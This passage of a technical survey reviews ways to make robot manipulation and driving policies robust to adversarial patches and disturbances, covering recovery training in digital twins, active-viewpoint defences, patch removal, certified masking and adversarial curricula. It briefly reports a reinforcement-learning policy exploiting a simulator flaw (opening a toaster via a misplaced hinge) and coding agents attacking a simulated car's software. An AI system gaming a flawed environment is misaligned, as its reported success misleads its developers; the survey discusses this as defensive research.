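| Offline adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Recovery, single duration | 41.0% | 21.8% | 84.5% | 40.5% |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Ordinary image augmentation did not help, but all three methods that used adversarial patches helped considerably without clearly reducing clean performance. Each figure comes from only 26 or 28 starting situations, repeated for three training runs. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their adapter works better than pasting patches onto expert images.

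The choice of teacher may explain why that result seems to contradict the case for training on disturbed states. The training set kept a state only if the original policy could finish the task from there once the patch was removed, which discarded 152 of 303 candidates on LIBERO-Long. The adapter then copied the original policy's actions, so it learned to ignore a patch in more states but not to recover from states where the original policy had failed. Learning to recover from those states requires a better expert or a reward.

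The delay affected success more than the choice among the three methods did. Waiting five chunks instead of one cut the adapter's success by more than half on both suites. The delay represents the time before an alarm switches the robot to a backup policy, and a team can avoid it by running the retrained policy from the start.

### Moving the object just before the grasp

*HyperSim*, by Dong and colleagues, uses a motion planner as the expert. Its simulated scenes combine a splat of the real room, built from camera images and laser measurements, with a work area that a program fills with objects. The program has 18 rules for arranging them, such as putting one object near the left edge of another.

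The planner divides each movement into an approach and a grasp. The approach ends when the gripper enters a small hemisphere around the plug. The program then makes its random move of 2 to 20 cm per axis and turns the plug, and the planner works out a new approach from wherever the gripper is. This can happen up to three times on one path, a limit that Dong and colleagues chose to keep the paths smooth and reasonably short. The wrist camera therefore records the plug from many unusual angles, and each view is paired with a movement that leads back to the plug.

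In the main test, a person moved the object while the real robot was reaching for it. The three policies were versions of π0, each trained on the same 35 human demonstrations plus one of three sets of simulated data. The last column of the table comes from a separate test without disturbances, in which the policies were trained on simulated data alone and were allowed three attempts.

| Simulated data | Gripper reached the moved object | Success at first attempt | Undisturbed scenes, simulated data only |
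|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths | 30% | 25% | 55% |
| Disturbed paths | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Disturbed paths, splat rendering | 80% | 60% | 75% |

Training on the disturbed paths mainly improved the robot's ability to approach the object again after it moved. The gripper reached the object in 16 of 20 trials, and the robot completed the task at the first attempt in 12, so several of the remaining failures occurred during or after the grasp. HyperSim disturbs the object only before contact, so the robot gets no practice with a plug that slips while it is being carried.

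Photorealistic rendering did not improve the success rate when a person moved the object. In undisturbed scenes, it raised success by 5 or 10 percentage points in all four comparisons, which covered π0 and a smaller policy, ACT, each with and without the human demonstrations. Those gains amount to one or two more successes in 20 trials, so an effect that small could easily have gone unnoticed in the disturbance test.

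The disturbances also made the plug's positions and angles more varied. Without them, the positions clustered near the centre of the workspace and the angles covered mainly half of the full range. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing the plug in more places rather than from practising recovery. A control set in which the plug's position varied widely between attempts, but stayed fixed during each one, would separate the two effects.

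An adversarial version of HyperSim could use CMA-ES to choose the direction, angle and timing of each bump instead of moving the plug at random. The planner would still supply the correction.

### Correcting the policy's own failures

Random bumps may miss the mistakes that a particular policy tends to make. In *GSWorld*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) find those mistakes by running DAgger in a reconstructed scene. They first train a policy on 100 successful attempts by a motion planner, then run the policy in the scene and collect its failures. They reset each failed attempt to a randomly chosen earlier moment when the task was still possible, and the planner completes the task from there. Each later round adds another 100 of these corrections to the training data.

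They tested four tasks on a real Franka arm, including stacking cans and pouring sauce onto bread. For comparison, they trained policies from scratch on the same number of ordinary planner demonstrations. The table gives average scores, with half credit for partial success.

| Total recordings | Real robot, ordinary data | Real robot, DAgger | Simulation, ordinary data | Simulation, DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
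| 100 | 30% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| 200 | 32.5% | 38.75% | 38% | 46% |
| 300 | 40% | 47.5% | 44% | 54.5% |
| 400 | 43.75% | 56.25% | 51% | 65% |
| 500 | 55% | 63.75% | 60% | 75% |

On the real robot, ordinary demonstrations alone raised the score from 30% to 55%, so most of the rise to 63.75% came from having more data. Corrections added the other 8.75 points, equivalent to three or four extra successes in 40 attempts, with ten real trials per policy on each task. DAgger finished ahead on all four tasks, both in simulation and on the robot, so a real benefit is likely, though its size is uncertain. With 400 recordings it reached 56.25%, slightly more than ordinary data achieved with 500.

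The method can also start from a policy trained on real demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues improved such a policy for an xArm robot by running DAgger in the twin. This version suits a team that has a working robot and wants to reduce its failures without recreating each one by hand.

### Learning recovery from a reward

Some tasks have no planner that can solve them from every state. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward, such as a signal that a book is on the shelf, and can discover recovery movements that nobody demonstrated. *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (Li, Torne and colleagues, 2024) presents RialTo, a system built around this idea and the main precursor of current work on rebuilt scenes.

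A user scans the scene with a phone, cuts the resulting mesh into separate objects and marks the joints of drawers and doors. In a study with six users, this took 25 minutes on average, including about 15 minutes of active work. The training then has three stages:

1. A policy learns from about 15 real demonstrations and attempts the task in the twin. Its successful attempts provide simulated demonstrations that include the exact positions of all the objects.
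2. A teacher policy, which can read those positions, improves by reinforcement learning from varied starting states.
3. A student policy, which sees only the output of a depth camera, learns from the teacher by DAgger and also trains on the real demonstrations.

In simplified form, the teacher's objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\pi_{\theta}(a\mid s)$$

where R is the total reward, D contains the demonstrated actions a in states s, and λ sets the weight of imitation. The imitation term helps the teacher find its first successes. It also keeps the teacher close to movements that work on a real robot, which matters because RialTo uses one default mass and friction value for every object.

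Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning never succeeded in three of five tasks, and when it did succeed, it sometimes exploited errors in the twin. One policy opened a toaster by pushing on its underside, which worked only because the simulated hinge was slightly out of place. Learning directly from images was also impractical. A policy for opening a drawer reached 96% success after 12 hours with object positions as input, but only 1% after 35 hours with images.

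The table gives average real-world success across six tasks, with at least ten trials in each condition.

| Condition | Imitation of 15 demonstrations | RialTo |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in varied positions | 25% | 91% |
| Distracting objects added | 11% | 77% |
| Physical disturbances during the task | 5% | 75% |

These RialTo policies used 15 simulated demonstrations as well as 15 real ones, so they had more human data than the imitation policies. But results on the book task suggest that extra demonstrations alone would not close the gap. An imitation policy trained on 50 demonstrations, which took an hour and 45 minutes to collect, succeeded in 20% of disturbed trials, compared with 60% for RialTo.

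Li and colleagues also compared a policy trained in a twin of the target drawer with one trained on four drawers from a public collection of 3D models. On the real drawer, the first succeeded in 90% of trials and the second in 10%. Digital cousins of a scene can help a policy deal with new objects, but a few unrelated models don't adequately replace a model based on measurements of the real object.

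An imitation term can limit the policy's performance when the demonstrations are bad. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an arm that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle. When a change in the workspace makes the policy fail in a camera-synchronised digital twin, training resumes in the twin with a reward for approaching the target and a penalty for coming within 10 cm of an obstacle. An operator can add demonstrations in virtual reality.

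Sun and colleagues trained a separate network on human demonstrations and used it only to help estimate the value of actions. When the demonstrations stopped short of the target, the two versions of this method succeeded in 83% and 100% of simulated tests, while two methods with an imitation term succeeded in 0% and 17%. In a scene with a tall box, however, the imitation term gave 100% success and the separate network 17%. Neither approach was better in every scene, even for a simple reaching task, so a team should compare training with and without the imitation term in its own twin.

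### Keeping mistakes out of the lesson

A recording of a robot recovering from a mistake usually begins with the mistake. A policy that imitates the whole recording may learn, for example, to drop a towel as well as to pick it up again. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in two stages for two-armed robots.

The first stage cuts each recording at the point where the correction starts and stores the rest as a new episode. The second stage uses whole recordings, including rollouts that never recovered, and attaches a value between 0 and 1 to every frame. Successful and corrective actions get 1, and the actions that led to a mistake get 0. A frame at time t in a failed rollout of length T gets

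$$v_t=V\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^{3}$$

where V measures how closely the rollout resembled successful ones. If V is 0.8, the value falls from 0.8 at the start to 0.1 halfway through. The early part of a failure, which is often a sound approach, therefore still contributes to the training. The policy learns to choose actions according to the value it receives as an input. On the robot that input is always 1, so the policy needs no failure detector.

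In simulation, a program caused errors such as a slipping grasp, and a planner used exact positions to correct them. This process produced 6,392 recovery recordings without human help. On the real robot, people caused the errors and steered the arms back, because liquids and cloth are hard to script. The starting dataset for each real task had 200 demonstrations and 50 recoveries.

The towel-folding results show how much the arrangement of the data matters. Each figure comes from ten real trials. In the disturbed trials, a person moved an object, interfered with the arms or made an object slip.

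| Training data | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| With whole recovery recordings | 0% | Not tested |
| With corrections cut out as new episodes | 40% | 20% |
| Four times the recovery data, no values | 20% | 20% |
| The same data with values | 70% | 70% |

In a simulated test, the program held the gripper open for about a second as it tried to grasp. With the method, the success rate of π0.5 rose from 15.0% to 37.0% in standard scenes and from 15.4% to 43.0% in randomised ones. The protocol specifies 50 rollouts per task, but all 20 of the method's success rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each task was run only ten times. In real-world tests, the gains depended on the amount of recovery data. With the starting set, the full method succeeded in 30% of disturbed trials over four tasks, compared with 37.5% for its first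 stage alone. The headline rise from 20% to 75% comes from a test of two tasks, with 20 trials in all, after training on four times as much recovery data.

There are other ways to use such data besides the value labels. With twice the starting amount of data, an existing method called RECAP, which also tells the policy how good each action was, succeeded in 60% of disturbed trials on those two tasks, compared with 65% for RePO-VLA. Liufu and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of failure they studied, so RePO-VLA may not help with a new kind, such as the gripper blocking a camera.

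### An agent that builds the twin and the corrections

Writing error programs and planners for every task takes time. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give much of this work to a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises programs. The agent builds a twin in MuJoCo from recordings of the real robot, adjusting object positions and contact settings until a replayed movement matches the camera images.

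The agent then attempts the task in the twin, diagnoses its failures and develops a recovery skill for each, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg. The agent developed 25 skills for four tasks. Successful attempts train a task policy, and corrections train a separate recovery policy that follows short instructions. Like RePO-VLA, Recova keeps failed movements out of the training data, but it uses two policies instead of one policy and a value.

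On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the camera feeds. If something goes wrong, it calls the recovery policy and then checks whether the task can continue. If no learned skill applies or the recovery fails, a person steps in, and their demonstration is added to the data for the next round of DAgger.

Over four tasks with 20 real trials each, the initial task policy succeeded 23.8% of the time on average. Success rose to 77.5% after the DAgger rounds and to 87.5% with the recovery skills turned on. The gain from DAgger is far too large to be chance. The gain from the recovery skills, eight more successes in 80 trials, could more easily be chance, although success rose on every task. On one task, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first DAgger round and in none of seven in the fourth.

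Recova averaged 78.8% on LIBERO-Pro, a version of LIBERO with swapped objects and changed instructions, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier method. On MolmoSpaces, a benchmark of picking, placing, opening and closing, it averaged 64.9%, compared with 38.0%. Liu and colleagues did not test the complete system without the twin, so it is unclear how much the simulated practice contributed to these results. The real-robot gains also relied on human demonstrations and successful real rollouts.

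### Choosing an expert, a planner or a reward

The projects differ mainly in how they disturb the robot and who or what supplies the correction.

| Project | Source of difficult states | Source of corrections | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Patch Removal* | An optimised patch | The original policy with clean images | Exact restoration of saved states |
| HyperSim | Random moves of the object | Motion planner | 35 human demonstrations for the best results |
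| GSWorld | The policy's own failures | Motion planner | A check that the task is still possible |
| RialTo | Varied starting states and the robot's own exploration | Reinforcement learning | A success signal and about 15 demonstrations |
| RePO-VLA | Injected errors and the policy's own failures | Planner in simulation, people on the real robot | A learned measure of progress |
| Recova | Failures in the twin and on the robot | Coding agent and people | A vision-language model to monitor the task |

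Once a planner works, it is the source of corrections that needs the least human effort, because it can correct thousands of failures without supervision. It needs exact positions and a task made up of movements it can compute, so it suits rigid parts better than towels. It can also use information that the policy lacks. If the gripper hides the plug from both cameras, a planner still moves straight to it, but a policy that sees only images cannot learn that movement. RialTo assumes that the best action is the same for a teacher that has all the positions and a student that does not, and this assumption fails when something important is out of sight.

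Writing a reward function requires less knowledge of how to do the task, but reinforcement learning needs many more rollouts, and the learned policy can exploit any flaw in the digital twin. A person can correct almost any failure, including spilled liquid, but this takes operator time. In Sun and colleagues' study, one operator needed 230 attempts to record ten demonstrations that reached the target without a collision.

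For the bin-picking arm, a planner is the natural choice of expert, because the twin already contains the plug's position and the threat model requires a planner or a person to check that the task is solvable. A team could search for the bumps and delays that defeat the current policy, return the twin to the last moment from which the planner can still succeed, and record the planner's correction from there. If the threat model includes a patch, the patch should stay in view during the correction so that the policy learns to act correctly when it is off course and under attack. None of the projects in the table tests this combination. *Beyond Patch Removal* optimises its disturbance against the policy but has no better expert to learn from, while HyperSim and GSWorld have one but do not search for the worst disturbance.

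## Training the robot to move for a better view

A robot trained to recover from mistakes may also be able to avoid them if it can move its camera. A printed pattern works best from the views its maker optimised it for and is often less effective from others, as the flat patch was at steep angles in Lee and colleagues' wrist-camera tests. If an arm's estimate of the red plug's position is uncertain, the arm could therefore move its wrist camera to one side and look again before reaching.

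Extra views do not help automatically, because an attacker can optimise a patch for many views at once. The robot has to learn which views to collect and how to combine them.

### Embodied Active Defense

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, trained a system to do this. Their main test was face recognition. A patch worn like a pair of glasses makes the system either accept one person as another (impersonation) or fail to recognise someone it knows (dodging). The system has two trained parts:

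$$\{\hat y_t,\,b_t\}=f(o_t,\,b_{t-1};\,\theta),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(b_t;\,\phi)$$

The perception model f takes the current image o and a summary b of the earlier images. It outputs a prediction ŷ and an updated summary. The movement policy π uses the summary to choose a camera rotation a. The system collects up to four views.

Training the movement policy requires knowing how a different rotation would have changed the next prediction. A real camera gives no such gradient, so Wu and colleagues used EG3D, a neural network that renders a face from any angle. In this stand-in for the real environment, the new camera angle s is exactly the old angle plus the rotation, and the image depends smoothly on the angle. The chain rule then gives

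$$\frac{\partial L_{t+1}}{\partial \phi}=\frac{\partial L_{t+1}}{\partial o_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial o_{t+1}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}\cdot\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial \phi}$$

This is much like the calculation that finds harmful textures, but it adjusts the camera's movement instead of a surface colour. A splat-based digital twin could supply the same gradient, since its images also change smoothly with the camera's position.

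Training the perception model and the movement policy together from scratch was unstable, because an untrained perception model gives the policy poor guidance. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the perception model alone on random camera movements first, then trained both together.

They put patches with uniformly random colours in 40% of the training data but did not run an attack during training, so this part of the method is domain randomization. They argue that, with enough draws, the random patches include every harmful one. That is true only as the number of draws approaches infinity. Even if each of a patch's 7,500 colour values could only be high or low, there would be 2⁷⁵⁰⁰ patterns, so random draws would practically never produce an optimised patch.

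### What each part contributed

The table shows the share of impersonation attempts that succeeded as Wu and colleagues added parts to the system. GenAP patches weaken when the view changes, while 3DAdv patches are optimised over a range of views. The test used 100 pairs of faces, and the patch covered 8% of the image.

| System | GenAP patch | 3DAdv patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original recogniser, one view | 99% | 98% |
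| Original recogniser, several random views | 8% | 77% |
| Trained perception model, random movement | 22% | 31% |
| Trained perception model and movement | 7% | 11% |
| The same, with random patches in training | 5% | 7% |

Random views were enough to defeat most GenAP patches but few 3DAdv patches. Learning to combine the views and learning where to look account for most of the improvement against 3DAdv. The random training patches added about four percentage points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. (Another table in the paper gives 89% instead of 98% for the original recogniser.)

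Accuracy without a patch rose slightly, from 88.9% to 90.5%. A recogniser adversarially trained on rectangular patches was 79.6% accurate, and 3DAdv patches still fooled it in 90% of impersonation attempts. The comparison favours the moving system because it saw up to four images, while the other saw one.

The gain was smaller in a driving simulator with patches on billboards. One attack lowered an object detector's score from 46.6 to 30.6 out of 100, and the moving system scored 39.4, recovering just over half the loss.

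### Learning to look by reinforcement

The original movement policy favours whichever next view reduces uncertainty most. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, found that this short-sighted choice often sent the camera back to views it had already seen. Their successor, Rein-EAD, uses reinforcement learning over 16 steps, so it needs no gradient through the environment and can train in an ordinary simulator. The reward for each step is

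$$r_t=L(\hat y_{t-1},y)-\gamma\,L(\hat y_t,y)$$

where L is the prediction loss and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Suppose the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.2, then 1.5, then 0.3. With γ = 1, the rewards are 0.8, −0.3 and 1.2, and their sum is 1.7, the total fall in the loss. The policy can therefore accept a worse view on the way to a much better one, while still getting feedback at every step.

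The reward has to use the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues rewarded lower uncertainty alone, 3DAdv impersonations succeeded in 11.4% of cases instead of 7.4%. They suggest that such a reward can encourage confident mistakes.

Rein-EAD also replaces the random patches with patches optimised against the frozen recognition network. Preparing them took about 20 minutes on eight graphics cards. Using optimised patches is closer to adversarial training, but the patches stay fixed while the rest of the system learns.

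In a driving simulator, four attacks using patches on the sides of vehicles lowered a detector's average precision from 81% to between 28% and 39%. With Rein-EAD, average precision under the same attacks was between 82% and 83%.

### Attackers who know about the movement

An attacker who knows the defence can design a patch for the views the camera is likely to collect. The table gives the success rates of four such attacks that Wu and colleagues tried on the original system.

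| Attack | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise the patch over random camera movements | 22% | 8% |
| Corrupt the running summary | 10% | 1% |
| Make the movement policy keep the camera still | 17% | 9% |
| Follow the exact gradient through all four steps | 16% | 7% |

The attack that used the exact gradient did worse than the one that used random movements, even though the exact gradient contains more information about the defence. Wu and colleagues suspect the gradients became too small or too large to guide the search. A better search might therefore exceed 22%.

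In the worst cases, dodging attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Rein-EAD and impersonation attacks 7%. But Yang and colleagues could not run the exact-gradient attack through all 16 steps because it needed too much memory, so part of the apparent improvement may come from weaker testing. Patch size also mattered. When the patch covered 12% of the image, ordinary 3DAdv dodging succeeded about 34% of the time against Rein-EAD and 35% against the original.

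The largest change came in a test with scanned everyday objects, where white-box attacks on the recogniser alone fooled Rein-EAD in 3% to 4% of cases, but an attack that took the defence into account fooled it in 29%. Moving the camera still helped, since the best single-view defence failed in 45% of cases under such an attack. But testing only with attacks on the recogniser had understated Rein-EAD's failure rate by a factor of about seven.

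### Time, space and fixed cameras

Both studies tested recognition but not manipulation, and the camera moved freely around a target with no penalty for extra views. On a robot arm, the movement takes far longer than the roughly 12 milliseconds of computing the papers report. If each new view takes half a second, the three moves between four views add 1.5 seconds to a pick, or about two hours over 5,000 picks a day. Fifteen moves per pick would add more than ten hours. A practical system would have to look again only when its prediction is uncertain, or be trained with a penalty for each movement.

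The arm also needs room to move the camera. In the face tests, the camera could turn about 20° to either side. A wrist camera 30 cm from the plug would have to move about 10 cm sideways to change its angle that much, which a deep bin may not allow. The object tests used a half-circle, which would require even more room.

A fixed overhead camera alone isn't enough for this defence. The robot could turn the object or rely more on its wrist camera, but the attacker may have designed the patch for that camera too. The running summary also depends on all the views showing the same scene, and the earlier views are out of date once the gripper has bumped the plug.

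Learned movement can replace retraining on patches when the robot recognizes objects in a separate step, such as identifying the right plug before the arm reaches for it. The camera must be free to move, and the task must allow the delay. A VLA that chooses actions directly from images must still act well with the patch in view, so extra views can supplement its retraining but not replace it. Extra views also offer less protection against a texture that covers every side of an object.

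### Removing suspect parts of the image

Other defences correct the robot's camera images while it works, without changing its path. They address misleading patterns in the image but do not teach a policy to handle a late command or a moved plug, so those parts of the threat model still require training.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's attention to find a patch. It looks for regions that hold attention over time and discounts those where the arm and gripper should be, based on the robot's known geometry. It then tries nine edits, such as blurring a region or filling it in from its surroundings. It favors edits that draw attention away from the region and make the policy more certain of its action, provided that a different kind of edit leaves a similar pattern of attention elsewhere. It repeats the full search every 20 control steps.

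OpenVLA succeeded in 69% of clean LIBERO rollouts. The next table gives its success rates with patches from four attacks.

| Patch | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| UADA | 0% | 53% |
| EDPA | 3% | 54% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 55% |
| UPA | 9% | 38% |

On another policy, NORA, success under UADA rose only from 37% to 40%. RECLAIM also reduced success on long tasks. Without a patch, the success rate on LIBERO-Long fell from 50% to 30%. That is a difference of only four rollouts out of 20, but the rate also fell by 25 points with plain grey patches and with shuffled-pixel patches, each tested over 60 rollouts. Each full search took almost six seconds, which is a serious delay for an arm handling moving parts.

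Zhu and colleagues made all the patches in advance, so an attacker could still try to design one that survives the edits or spreads attention more thinly. RECLAIM is a reasonable stopgap when a team cannot retrain a policy, if the task tolerates pauses. Against an attacker who knows about RECLAIM, it should be used only alongside retraining. Retraining with SARF gave OpenVLA higher success rates under UADA, UPA and EDPA, though the tests used different copies of the patches.

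### Comparing the robot seen with the joints felt

A patch can change where a policy appears to see the arm but not the readings from the arm's joint sensors. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use this difference to detect attacks. They calculate where the arm should appear from the joint positions and the camera's calibration. They then compare each tile's visual features with typical features of the robot and the background, and measure

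$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,d_k^{2}}$$

Here πₖ is the share of robot-like evidence in tile k, and dₖ is the tile's distance from the region where the arm should be. If 90% of the evidence lies in that region and 10% lies on a patch 100 pixels away, D is about 32 pixels. When D exceeds a threshold, the program identifies the tiles that raised it and hides them from the visual encoder one at a time until D falls or the program reaches a limit.

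The check is well suited to patches that resemble a robot arm, which several attacks produce. It is less suited to patches that change only where the plug appears to be. Wang and colleagues therefore tested two adaptive attacks. One preserved the features of the real robot, and the other kept D small while disturbing the policy. Both became less effective, which suggests that avoiding detection limits the attacker, though a weakened attack can still make some rollouts fail.

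Their threat model also assumes that the attacker has a public base model but not the final policy, whereas the bin-picking example allows white-box access. In that example, the check should be used alongside retraining, as an alarm that stops the arm. It could replace retraining only where transferred patches are the only concern and tests show that hiding the suspect tiles restores enough success. The check requires trustworthy joint readings and an accurately calibrated camera.

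### What a certificate guarantees

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee for patches up to a chosen size. Wherever such a patch appears, at least one of the program's masks can cover it completely. For example, 75-pixel square masks spaced 38 pixels apart can cover any patch up to 38 pixels on a side.

The program hides one region and asks the policy for an action. It then adds each of the other masks in turn and checks that the action barely changes. One of these second masks must have hidden the patch. If every check passes, the executed action Â satisfies

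$$d(A^{\text{clean}}_{i,j},\,\hat A)\le\tau\,(Q_{i,j}+\varepsilon)$$

where A^clean is what the policy would do in the same state with masks i and j in place and no patch visible. The distance d compares the two actions, Q is the normal variation for that pair of masks, τ is a tolerance set on clean rollouts, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. The guarantee holds for any pattern, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence, and the patch may move between decisions. If all the decisions in a rollout pass, it covers the whole rollout.

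This guarantee covers only the robot's actions. It implies task success only under the assumption that every rollout whose actions stay within these tolerances succeeds. Lu and colleagues set the tolerances so that at least half of clean rollouts should pass, but accepting more would make the guarantee looser.

On LIBERO with patches, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94% of rollouts, all of them certified. π0.5 succeeded in 91%, or 77% counting only certified rollouts. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch and four with one. With both the patch and the defence, it succeeded in six, three of them certified. The difference between four and six could easily be chance.

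CertVLA can replace retraining against small patches if the policy already works well with parts of its view hidden. OpenVLA first needed fine-tuning on masked images, so CertVLA did not eliminate retraining in that case. The checks also take computing time, since each decision with 64 masks needs at least 66 runs of the policy, and up to 4,161 if the early masks fail.

The size limit applies to the patch's image in each camera, not to the printed sheet. A patch on the bin wall may look small from the head camera but fill much of the wrist camera's view as the gripper descends. The program cannot detect when the image exceeds the limit and may still issue a certificate that guarantees nothing. Before relying on the certificate, a team should use the twin to measure the largest image of the patch along typical grasps.

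## Repeating attack and retraining over many rounds

Masks and alarms leave the policy's weaknesses in place. Retraining removes some of them, but it also changes the policy's behaviour elsewhere, so the worst scene for the new policy may be one that the old policy handled well. Suppose the bin-picking arm hits the wall when the plug lies against the left side of the bin, and retraining teaches it to approach from the right. An object on the right may now block the arm. The scenes saved from the first search are unlikely to reveal this new weakness, because that search targeted the original policy.

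An attacker can exploit a defence added in an earlier round. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attack and defend the software of a simulated self-driving car. In the third generation, the defending agent added a program that could take over the controls, and the car reached its goal in all five matches. The program left the controls alone whenever it detected control commands from another source. In the fourth generation, an attacker sent such commands on purpose, and the car crashed.

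### Alternating between the adversary and the policy

Pinto and colleagues gave the basic procedure in 2017, for simulated robots that learn to balance and walk. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, and the two networks take turns to learn:

1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the policy for a set number of rollouts.
2. Keep the policy fixed and train the adversary for a set number of rollouts.
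3. Return to the first step.

In the notation of the min-max formula, round k is approximately

$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim A_k}\big[L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\big],\qquad A_{k+1}=\arg\max_{A}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim A}\big[L(x+\delta,y;\theta_{k+1})\big]$$

where the adversary A is a probability distribution over the permitted changes δ. Each turn improves one side against a frozen opponent, so the procedure has no general guarantee of reaching the solution of the min-max problem. If the policy's turn is too long, the policy learns the habits of one adversary.

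A team can replace the learned adversary with a new search, such as CMA-ES, in each round. With *Eva-VLA*'s limit of 500 rollouts per search, eight rounds of three searches each would take up to 12,000 rollouts for one task.

### Rewarding scenes that are hard but solvable

Regret steers the adversary away from impossible scenes, such as the plug under a steel plate, by comparing the current policy with the best policy for the same scene:

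$$\text{regret}(\delta;\theta)=L(x+\delta,y;\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L(x+\delta,y;\theta')$$

When the average loss equals the failure rate, regret is the part of that rate that a better policy could avoid. The table gives made-up values for three scenes in the bin task.

| Scene | Current failure rate | Lowest possible failure rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp moved to the left | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
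| Plug on its side against the wall | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Heavy steel plate over the plug | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A pure worst-case adversary chooses the steel plate in every round, so the policy never trains on the other two scenes. A regret-based adversary first chooses the plug against the wall. If retraining cuts the failure rate there to 20%, the regret for that scene falls to 10 points, and the adversary moves on to the lamp.

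In practice, nobody knows the lowest possible failure rate. A team can estimate it with the planner from its solvability check, but the planner does not depend on the cameras. The estimated regret may stay high in a scene that no camera-based policy can solve, leaving the adversary stuck as before. A second policy with the same cameras gives a fairer comparison, though it may have the same weaknesses.

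Yoo and colleagues avoid the estimate by waiting to see whether training helps. The agent that proposes scenes receives the score

$$U=(1-s_0)\,\max(0,\;s_{\text{end}}-s_0)$$

where s₀ is the success rate before the policy trains on the scene and s_end is the rate two cycles later. If success with the plug against the wall rises from 20% to 80%, the score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A rise from 80% to 90% with the moved lamp scores only 0.02, and the steel plate scores zero. The two-cycle delay also means that a repair earns nothing if the next one undoes it. However, a solvable scene scores zero too if the training method is too weak to solve it.

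### Hostile traffic in scenes rebuilt from logs

Self-driving research offers direct evidence on whether training scenes are solvable and in what order to use them. Simulators can replay recorded traffic, and an adversary can change one vehicle's path to threaten the car under test. These rebuilt scenes contain a road map and vehicle paths but no photographic copy of the street, so the results help with choosing scenes but not with making camera images realistic.

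*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents AlignADV, which trains a driving policy on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A network proposes 32 paths for a nearby vehicle, and the program picks a plausible one that is likely to cause a collision with the car the current policy is driving. The objective is the min-max formula with the added condition that at least one policy must be able to drive through the scene safely.

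A rule-based expert tests this condition by driving through each altered scene. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. Mei and colleagues then fine-tune the network to prefer solvable paths. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, or from 3.9% of the total to 0.1%. The scenes were still dangerous, since the average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds.

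The expert knows every other vehicle's future path, so it may survive a scene in which a driver without that knowledge has no time to react. It also avoids collisions only by braking or accelerating, so the filter may reject a scene in which swerving would prevent a collision.

AlignADV also chooses which scenes to practise. Every 25,000 simulation steps, a second network predicts the current policy's chance of success, p, in each stored scene. Its inputs include the policy's actions in 149 fixed test situations, so it doesn't need to run every scene again. Each scene's sampling weight is 1 − p, so a scene with a 20% chance of success comes up four times as often as one with an 80% chance. Without the solvability filter, this rule would give impossible scenes the largest weight.

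The table gives crash rates after a million training steps.

| Training scenes | Ordinary traffic | Hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Attacks from an earlier generator, CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes sampled at random | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes sampled by predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Each change lowered the crash rate, but results varied by one to four percentage points between training runs and the independent test set had only 98 scenes, so the gain from the solvability filter alone is uncertain. Mei and colleagues also report that the full method needed 40.6% fewer steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16%. CAT's final rate was 15.95%, just under that threshold, so a slightly higher threshold could have given a much smaller reduction.

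SAGE controls how hard and how frequent the attacks are. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, fine-tune one path generator to favour collisions and another to favour realistic driving. They then mix the two sets of parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{realistic}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{hostile}}$$

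Raising λ makes the traffic more aggressive without retraining the generator. The dual curriculum gradually raises λ and raises the chance of a hostile episode from 10% at the start of training to 90% halfway through. Each new attack uses the policy's recent driving, so the attacks adapt as the policy changes.

Nie and colleagues tested the trained policies against three attack generators, including a rule-based one that plans an aggressive cut-in or block. The middle columns of the table give crash rates.

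| Trained on | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks | Ordinary traffic | Route completed in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% | 16% | 77% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% | 18% | 67% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 35% | 29% | 13% | 63% |
| Recorded traffic | 44% | 45% | 46% | 23% | 72% |

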